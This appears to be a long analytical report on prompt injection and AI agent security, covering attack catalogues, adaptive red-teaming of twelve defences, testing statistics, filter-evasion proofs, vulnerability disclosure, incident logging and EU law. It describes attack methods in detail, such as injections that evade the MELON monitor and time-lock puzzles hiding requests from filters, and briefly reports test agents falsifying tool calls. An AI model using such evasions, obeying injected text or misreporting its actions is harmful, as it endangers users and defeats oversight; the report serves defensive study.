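Researchers who consider the danger overstated can point out that attackers prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. The newer catalogue by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, since it contains hardly any cases of real harm from prompt injection. On this view, a company should spend its next security budget on passwords and staff training before buying a filter for hidden instructions.

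Others argue that agents' growing access is making such records out of date. Pustozerova and colleagues plot incidents from the OECD's monitor and find that a large fraction involve language models and agents, and that a significant fraction of these are security-related. However, their security category includes cases with an official vulnerability number, and a flaw can receive such a number without anyone having used it to cause harm. EchoLeak has one, although Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

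A separate part of the dispute is about criminals using AI to attack targets of any kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares trends from 2024 to 2025 with the evidence of AI's contribution to them.

| Activity | Reported trend | AI's contribution, as the review judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Identity-based attacks up 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely |
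| Theft of data and passwords | Attempts to steal credentials up 23% | Limited, probably secondary to other causes |
| Development of attacks | Attackers turn newly published flaws into exploits faster | Some, but probably secondary |

These judgements support one of the sceptics' claims, that AI had mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale rather than created new kinds of attack. But attackers' existing preference for phishing doesn't show that AI has changed little, because phishing is also where the evidence that AI helps them is strongest. The figures are uncertain because they come mainly from incident and threat reports, and some of the increase could reflect better detection.

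The review's account of what AI can do alone was soon out of date. In February it said that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish, partly because such systems lost track of long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors. GTG-1002 still had people making the main decisions. The Hugging Face break-in in July shows that the strongest models can sustain a long intrusion, though OpenAI's test agents ran without the safeguards of its products and with far more computing power than most criminals could buy.

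AI providers can still interrupt some attacks by suspending the attacker's account. For example, researchers have found experimental malware that gets new code from an AI service while it runs, to evade antivirus software, and a suspension cuts off that code. Attackers can avoid this dependence by running a model with public weights on their own machines. Defenders benefit from the same abilities. In the final of a US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. But unlike attackers, operators of critical services need evidence that a tool is reliable before they can use it.

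The package attacks of 2026 are hard to count as evidence for either side. The attackers used compromised suppliers and stolen credentials, as the sceptics would expect, but the worms also used coding assistants. People compiling a database could reasonably record them as ordinary supply-chain attacks or as attacks on AI systems, and their choice would change the number of AI attacks in the database.

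Attackers might switch from phishing to prompt injection as more people use AI agents. Phishing can work on anyone with an inbox, while an injected instruction works only if the recipient's agent reads the message and can do something valuable. Suppose 5% of recipients have such an agent, and both kinds of message cost the same to send. To match phishing, injection must then succeed 20 times as often per suitable recipient, or bring in 20 times as much per success. If half of all recipients have such an agent, the factor falls to two. More resistant models and limits on what agents may do make injection less profitable. The low number of documented injections is therefore good evidence about past attacks, but weaker evidence about what will happen once many more people give agents access to their mail and money.

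## What testing can and cannot show

Records of past attacks can't show how well a system will withstand new ones, so developers also attack their own systems before release. Testers try some inputs and count the failures, but an attacker needs only one input that works. If a system fails on an input *x* with probability *f*(*x*), testers estimate the average of *f* over the inputs they chose, while a persistent attacker searches for the input where *f* is highest.

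Random testing can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find. Suppose a dangerous request has a million possible wordings and 20 of them get past a model's refusals. A tester who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 98% chance of missing all 20. An attacker who learns something from each refusal may need far fewer tries to find one.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that for about a decade, leading conferences published defences against images altered to fool AI systems, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such images.

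Attacks on image models take little computation because a program can use the gradient to adjust every pixel slightly. This is much harder with text, which consists of separate tokens. One well-known gradient method uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. Designers of defences for language models therefore mostly tested their work against old lists of attacks or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that done in image research ten years earlier.

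The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. All its attacks used the same loop: propose some texts, score how close each comes to success, keep the best and use them to propose better ones. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient method calculated which tokens to change. The team used it against only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a model wrote an attack, saw the response and its score, and tried again, five times per session. Training then adjusted the model towards the attacks that had scored well.
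- In an evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injected texts and watched how the agent responded.

The table gives the highest success rate that the paper's main text reports for an automated attack on each defence. The originally reported rates for most of the defences were near zero.

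| Type | How it is meant to work | Defences and attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a safety instruction | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for hostile text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, about 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
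| Secret knowledge | Checks the model with a task the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task; MELON, 95% |

MELON illustrates why knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to an injection, since the second run did not include the user's request. Without a description of this defence, the evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of cases. When the researchers supplied one, the search produced injections that told the agent to ignore them during a summary. The harmful call then appeared only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

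Nasr and colleagues generously assumed that the attacker had ample computing power and knew the defence. When they attacked filters, they also gave the search the filter's confidence score. A case counted as broken if any of up to 800 queries worked, so 95% is not the success rate of a single message. The attacker's budget may matter less than this suggests, because successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro with a defence typically needed 14 to 46 queries. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant can't watch its responses, but may be able to practise on a copy of the same product.

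The competition gives some idea of how much harder a defence makes an attack. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Participants together broke all 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted. The search broke 69% of them, and the best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%.

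The results don't cover defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads untrusted text. The team left these out because their structure would block the attack in most of the chosen scenarios.

### What a clean result means

Suppose each trial of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

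(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Attackers broke none of 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5's safeguards were on, and dividing 3 by 129 gives the upper bound of about 2.3%. They had ten tries at each scenario, but dividing 3 by 1,290 would give too low a bound, because repeated tries at one scenario aren't independent. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure.

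The bound also applies only to trials like those in the test. Nasr and colleagues first tried a standard attack text on GPT-5 Mini in 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, and it never worked. By the formula, its true success rate could be up to 3.7%. Their evolutionary search, which could change the text, then succeeded in 75% of the cases. The two results are compatible because the bound applied only to the fixed text.

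Testing with the fixed text also didn't show which defences worked better. Its success rate stayed at 0% when the researchers added any of seven defences to GPT-5 Mini, while the search's success rate ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI's filter.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer who expects a billion requests can't test a billion in advance, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from smaller tests. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. The paper calls the chance of the unwanted answer the request's elicitation probability. A tester learns more from measuring this probability than from seeing a single refusal, because it shows how close the request came to getting that answer.

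Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large enough *n*, Jones and colleagues found that roughly

−log *Q*(*n*) = *A* · *n*^(−*β*),

where *A* and *β* are constants. Best-of-N jailbreaking follows a curve of the same shape, but there *N* counts tries at each request and the curve gives the share of requests that succeed. Taking logarithms again turns the curve into a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extend.

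Suppose, with invented numbers, that *Q* is one in a million for 100 requests and one in 10,000 for 1,000. This tenfold increase in requests reduces −log *Q* by a third, and each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third of what remains. The forecast is therefore about one in 460 for 10,000 requests and one in 60 for 100,000.

To check the method, the team generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler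 statistical method.

The inventors ran this check themselves, and most of it measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings. The forecasts also assume that people will keep sending the same kinds of requests as in the test. They can show a developer that a test with no failures came close to having one, but they don't cover an attacker who changes a request after each refusal.

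### What AI-run attack search adds

Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red can search for such changes without a person writing each attempt. The attacking model doesn't have to be large. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model that no longer refused to write attacks. With about 250 tries per task, the model hijacked agents running on GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5% of 40 tasks, and agents running on Qwen3.6-27B in 70%.

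Different automated attacks can give very different results for the same model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attack strings computed with a gradient method on open models worked against GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. In most types of task, the gradient method also did worse than a search in which one model rewrites attacks and another scores them. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the tester chose a poor attack.

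Test results also depend on the strength of the attacking model. Nasr et al. broke MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker. He et al. used the same kind of search with their 4-billion-parameter model and succeeded in only 12.5% of tasks. But He et al. also tested a smaller version of MetaSecAlign on different tasks and allowed fewer tries, so the attacker may not explain the whole difference.

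Automated attackers also tend to repeat themselves. Their training rewards success, so an attacker that finds one working trick can keep earning rewards by reusing it across tasks. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system that learned seven attack strategies, two of which supplied about 80% of its stored examples.

This repetition may weaken the agents that developers train on such collections. He and colleagues compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that were not used to train either. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, and the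 copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection was hijacked in 11.

The table shows the worst result in each of the team's four comparisons. It also includes PIPETTE, the team's own attack tool, which collected the most attacks for both models. In imitation training, the model learns to copy correct actions, while in reinforcement learning it tries the tasks itself and is rewarded for finishing them without obeying the injection.

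| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked, RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked, PISmith's attacks | Tasks hijacked, PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

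Zorz (2026) correctly reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of four tests. But two of the three differences amount to one or two tasks, and even a gap of 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if both copies were equally easy to hijack. The comparison is also between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training on more attacks is worse than no training. PIPETTE's results are evidence against any simple rule that larger collections do harm.

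He and colleagues think variety is part of the explanation. They had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, and scored how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for a successful attack that its list can't explain, reached about 0.60. The two older tools also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers found that it could satisfy this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

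The team did not check the scores against human judgements and does not claim that repetition is the only cause. Still, a vendor's count of blocked attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how many different methods the attacks used.

An attacking model can also raise its automated score without revealing anything useful about a defence. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their model did this by repeating a phrase many times, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. An attack that passes such a check proves that a weakness exists, but a defence may still have weaknesses that a search fails to find.

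### Two theoretical limits

In 2023 Wolf and colleagues proved the result that Vassilev and colleagues cite, that some prompt can draw out any behaviour with a probability above zero. The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with a small weight *α* on the bad writer. Text that the bad writer would be more likely to produce shifts the weight towards that writer. In a simplified version, each sentence of the prompt is *r* times as likely to come from the bad writer, and after *k* sentences the odds are

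*α*/(1 − *α*) · *r*^*k*.

If *α* is one in a billion and *r* is 10, the two writers are equally likely after nine sentences, and after twelve the bad one is about 1,000 times as likely as the good one. If training lowers *α* by another factor of 1,000, the attacker only needs to add three sentences.

The argument depends on the model updating on its prompt in roughly this way, and on the two writers being easy enough to tell apart. A real model may become more cautious in response to a long hostile prompt. The developer can also limit prompt length or have a separate filter inspect prompts.

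*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on prompt filters. For any source that produces a wide variety of harmless prompts, it constructs an attacker and a model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attacker's harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open, but only after a long calculation. The attacker picks two large primes *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and chooses a number *r*. The solution is the remainder of

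*r*^(2^*t*)

after division by *n*. Without the primes, finding it takes *t* squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The attacker knows the primes and can first replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent shrinks from 1,024 to 16. Both exponents give the solution 16, but the smaller one needs four squarings instead of ten.

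The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A program that writes harmless prompts normally uses random bits to choose between possible words, and the attacker gives it these bits instead. The resulting prompt reads like any other the program writes. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that can't perform *t* squarings can't detect the request.

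Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist. The theorem's stranger assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. They reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that took over $60 million. Jailbreaks written in a code that the model can read but its filter can't are a simpler version of the same problem. But a developer has no reason to train a model to solve hidden puzzles. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but not a good filter for a particular one.

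A filter that reads the model's internal numbers, as Anthropic's probe does, also falls outside the theorem. A filter could also reword each prompt, which could scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can get past this rewording filter too if watermarks exist that survive the same rewording, but they note that nobody can yet build a watermark that provably survives every meaning-preserving edit.

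Neither limit implies a high failure rate, because the proofs don't establish how often attackers would find a harmful prompt for a real product. They also don't rule out restrictions outside the model, such as requiring approval for every payment. Such restrictions help less against requests for dangerous information, because the answer itself is harmful.

### What mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification can cover every input in a range, which no number of tests can do when the range is continuous. Suppose one unit of a small network computes max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A program can pass these bounds to the next layer and continue until it has bounds on the network's answer.

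This simple method treats the units as if they varied independently, so the bounds tend to widen with every layer and may become too wide to prove anything. An exact method considers separately whether each unit's output is zero or positive. With 300 units, that allows up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. In 2017 Katz and colleagues found a way to rule out most combinations without examining them, and proved some properties of experimental networks of this size that were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Large language models are far larger, with billions of weights. Randomised smoothing works on image classifiers larger than the aircraft networks, but its guarantee covers only small changes to an input.

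Size is one obstacle to a proof. Another is that a proof needs an exact statement of what must hold, such as "no change smaller than *ε* alters the label". Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer, or of all the ways to reword a request without changing its meaning.

The ordinary code around a model is easier to verify than the model itself. An engineer can write a precise rule, such as that an agent must never send mail to an address outside an approved list. If a short program checks every tool call, the engineer may be able to prove that the program enforces this rule whatever the model outputs. The proof would not cover what the messages contain.

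## Reporting and repairing flaws that have no patch

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor reproduces the flaw, fixes the code and publishes the fix with a CVE number, so that customers can check whether their version is affected. This routine can handle some prompt injections. For one in the programming platform GitLab, a record republished by Luxembourg's computer incident centre, CIRCL, lists three ranges of affected versions, the first running from 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5. A company with version 17.6.4 knows it has to update. The update changes GitLab's software, but the model behind it may still follow injected instructions elsewhere.

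### What a CVE number can't describe

A flaw in the model itself may appear only some of the time. Suppose a hidden instruction works in 5% of attempts. If the vendor tries it 20 times, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that it never works, and the vendor may close the report. After retraining, the vendor would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and the result would apply only to the instruction as worded in the report.

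The same instruction may work on models from several companies, so a single product name can't identify them all. Listing a range of affected versions also works only if a repaired flaw stays repaired. Programmers can keep corrected code in every later version, but a new model learns its behaviour again, so the flaw may return.

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks, not to models. It sorts most proposed CVEs for models into faults in the surrounding software, supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. It would leave that behaviour to application designers. A CVE programme working group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get a number, and according to CVE Board minutes, it also places most of the problems in applications.

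This division is practical, because an application has a version that customers can update. But it leaves operators with no public entry to look up when the weakness is in the model. AVID, a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, doesn't fill this gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023. By comparison, the CVE programme published more than 67,000 records between January and 18 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

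CISA, which funds the CVE programme, wants AI companies to take a larger part in it (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026)). They could join the roughly 500 organisations that are allowed to assign CVE numbers. That would probably speed up the process, but a vendor that assigns numbers for its own products is also the first to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability.

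### When the vendor says nothing is wrong

In January 2026 the security company XM Cyber reported that someone with minimal permissions in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI systems, could take over internal accounts with much higher privileges. The Hacker News reports that an attacker could then read all chat sessions and the models' stored memories, or gain full control of a cluster of machines. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

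CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes design decisions and breaches of unwritten policies. By that definition, XM Cyber has a good case that the Vertex AI behavior is a vulnerability, since most customers would expect that a user with minimal permissions can't read everyone's chats. The vendor's intended design is a poor test of whether something needs repair. It would leave nothing to repair in Vertex AI, but Google fixed the Gemini calendar flaw even though reading a calendar and creating an event were both things Gemini was meant to do. Google's reply on Vertex AI left customers to protect themselves, and The Hacker News advised them to review every account with the "Viewer" role.

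Vendors also disagree about who is responsible. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes an attack that combines prompt injection with names that models invent, and includes replies from four companies that received a report of the attack.

| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Cline | The risk exists in any use of language models, and the company will consider warnings or other safeguards |
| Cursor | No bounty, because the programme excludes prompt injections that ask the AI to run untrusted instructions |
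| OpenAI | Out of scope without a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service |
| OpenClaw | Out of scope, because a trusted operator installed the attacker's content and prompt injection alone doesn't merit a CVE |

A company can refuse to pay for a report while accepting that the flaw exists. OpenClaw's rule is partly reasonable, since it requires evidence that an attack got past a specific barrier, such as a sandbox or an approval step, which a programmer could then repair. However, if the model supplied the attacker's invented name, the operator never really chose to trust that content. The flaw may go unrepaired when the model's maker holds the application responsible and the application's maker holds the user responsible.

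Many AI companies don't tell researchers which flaws they will accept reports about. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of these, 90% accepted reports about model extraction and 71% about prompt injection, but only 27% about jailbreaks and 17% about hallucinations.

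### What bounties reward

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a bounty programme that pays people to report safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, including the hijacking of agents through text an attacker controls. The unwanted behaviour must occur in at least half of attempts, and the programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private programmes for some of them (Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026)). Text that hijacks an agent in 10% of attempts would therefore not qualify, even though an attacker could send it to thousands of people.

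The flaw must also have a clear remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying it wants to reward bug fixes and can't pay for general product improvements. This requirement keeps the programme manageable, but a researcher may earn nothing for documenting a weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

Even generous payments for reported flaws can give a false impression of progress. Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested Claude Code Action, which runs Claude automatically on a software project. He found that a stranger could submit a proposed change with commands hidden in a tidy bug report. The agent's program approved the commands because they looked safe, ran them, and posted the output, including secrets, where the stranger could read it. Anthropic paid Meged for each flaw he reported and patched it. But he learned from each patch where to look next,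 and by the last round he could still recover secrets without connecting to an outside server (Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026)).

Meged objects that paying for each bypass separately lets a vendor treat the matter as closed while the design that allowed it remains. He prefers how Google handled a related flaw in Gemini CLI, publishing its response as an "Update to the Trust Model". Novee has an interest in this argument because it sells automated security testing, but several bypasses of the same design are good evidence for it. A vendor could keep the design flaw open in its own records and list the bypasses it has fixed so far.

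Competitions can pay for attacks without requiring a remedy. NIST describes them as a unique way to assess systems under pressure from attackers. But Dziemian and colleagues disclose that Anthropic, whose model had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's competition, proposed the contest and made suggestions about its design. It would be better if no developer helped to design a competition that tests its own model, though Anthropic's involvement doesn't invalidate the ranking, since Gray Swan built the tests and OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes also gave advice. Gray Swan has also run a public bug bounty for prompt injection, which Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists among the outside tests of Beam before release.

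### One report for many companies

A researcher whose attack works on five companies' models currently has to find and complete up to five different forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person accessed it, although developers need both to reproduce a flaw. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

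Longpre and colleagues built a form that sends one report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies. Researchers first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the form directs those reports to the proper authorities instead. Only six fields are required. The researcher chooses the recipients, and the system keeps no central copy by default.

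The team consulted 49 experts but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Wider distribution also carries a risk, because an unpatched attack could leak from any recipient. If a flaw has no remedy, a researcher who waits for a patch before publishing could wait forever. The researcher can instead publish the type of attack, the affected products and the useful restrictions, and give the exact text only to those who need it for testing.

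Researchers also need legal protection, because testing may break a product's terms of service. In a safe harbour, a company promises not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Longpre and colleagues consider such protection essential. But one company's promise can't bind another, so a researcher who tests an attack on models from five companies needs a promise from each.

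### What an incident report should record

One prompt and one answer may be enough to describe a simple chatbot's failure, but Pustozerova and colleagues argue that they are not enough for agents, whose failures can develop over many steps. Suppose a stranger sends an email in March that causes a user's mail assistant to store a false memory that a supplier has changed its bank account. When the user asks the assistant to pay that supplier in November, it pays the stranger. The November request and the assistant's reply both look normal. The table lists the main items that Pustozerova and colleagues want recorded and applies them to this example.

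| Item | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Memory reads and writes, with the source of outside data | The account number came from the March email |
| Tools available and tools used, with inputs and results | The assistant sent that number to the payment tool |
| Autonomy by design and autonomy in practice | Whether the user approved the payment or the assistant made it alone |
| Delegation and identity | Who started the task and whose permissions the assistant used |
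| Messages between agents | Whether another agent passed on the false number |

They also want the agent's reasoning text and full context, stored so that any alteration can be detected. This matters because a hijacked agent might change its own logs, and METR found falsified tool calls among OpenAI's test agents even when nobody had hijacked them.

Records this detailed create their own risks. They can contain private mail and trade secrets, and the proposed list includes authentication tokens, which a thief could reuse if they were still valid. An attacker might cause an incident at a company that has to report it, just to get confidential information into the report. If an agent reads or writes the reports, someone could also hide an injected instruction in them.

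Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company keeps from what it discloses. Public reports could use broad categories instead of a written account. But a rare combination of categories may still identify the victim, and very broad categories would hide differences that other operators need to know about. The list of evidence to keep is based on expert opinion and has not yet been shown to work in a real investigation. Storing everything on it would also be expensive.

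### What the law requires

By October 2026 the EU's AI Act had begun to apply, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed many of its requirements for high-risk systems. The postponed requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Part of the AI Act | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
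|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | An appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Logs, kept for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents | August 2026 |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 |

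Article 15 requires providers to take suitable measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, but it doesn't require them to remove every flaw. A provider could presumably keep a model with a known weakness if other controls make the system secure enough for its purpose.

The reporting duty in Article 73 depends on harm, so, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover a compromised agent that causes no serious harm or a vulnerability like EchoLeak. The duty also began before the logging requirements that would help a provider work out what had happened. Those requirements don't specify tool calls, memory changes or delegation. A provider that kept logs for only six months would also have lost the March email by November.

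Commitment 9 of the EU's voluntary code of practice gives more detailed instructions for reporting incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. According to the code, companies can't reconstruct all the necessary information after an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that AI regulators learn from EU aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details from reports and protects the people who file them from punishment.

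The 2025 AI Action Plan is a statement of US government policy and doesn't by itself require companies to report anything. Longpre and colleagues nonetheless cite it as a sign that incident reporting is becoming mandatory in the United States.

The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI systems, TS 104 223, and David C aligned his advice on prompt injection with them. He wants the people responsible for a system to know that some risk will remain after they have bought every protective product, and to manage it through design and monitoring. A company can do this without a patch, but it has to follow a standard only where a law or contract requires it.

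### What an operator can do

An operator usually can't retrain the model, but can decide what it is allowed to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent that pays invoices saves a company $50,000 a year. It reads 2,000 hostile emails a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a false payment of $40,000. The expected annual loss is 2,000 × 0.001 × $40,000 = $80,000, so the company would do better without the agent. If the company lets the agent pay only accounts that staff have already approved, and this blocks 90% of the false payments, the expected loss falls to $8,000 and the agent becomes worthwhile.

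Limiting access is the best first step because it works whatever the attacker writes. Confirmation is more flexible, since a person can allow an unusual but legitimate payment. To keep staff reading what they approve, the company could require confirmation only for payments to new accounts, which might mean a few requests a week instead of hundreds.

Monitoring catches some of the remaining attacks. David C points out that attackers probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. He advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. Monitoring is most useful when the company can still reverse the damage, for example by recalling a payment the same day. It is less useful when customers' data has been emailed out, because the company can't recall the email.

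Insurance covers part of the cost of an attack but does not make one less likely. It is also harder to offer when customers share a model. An insurer can plan for claims that arrive at a fairly steady rate, but if all its customers depend on one model, it may pay nothing for years and then have to pay all of them at once. It would therefore have to hold far more capital, charge more or limit its cover.

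Some uses remain too dangerous after all these measures, and the NCSC advises against using a language model for them. An agent that changes drug doses might benefit a hospital in almost every year, and so look good on average, but the hospital could still be right to refuse it if a single successful attack could harm many patients before anyone noticed. The hospital could instead let the agent propose doses from records that outsiders can't edit, and leave every change to a pharmacist.
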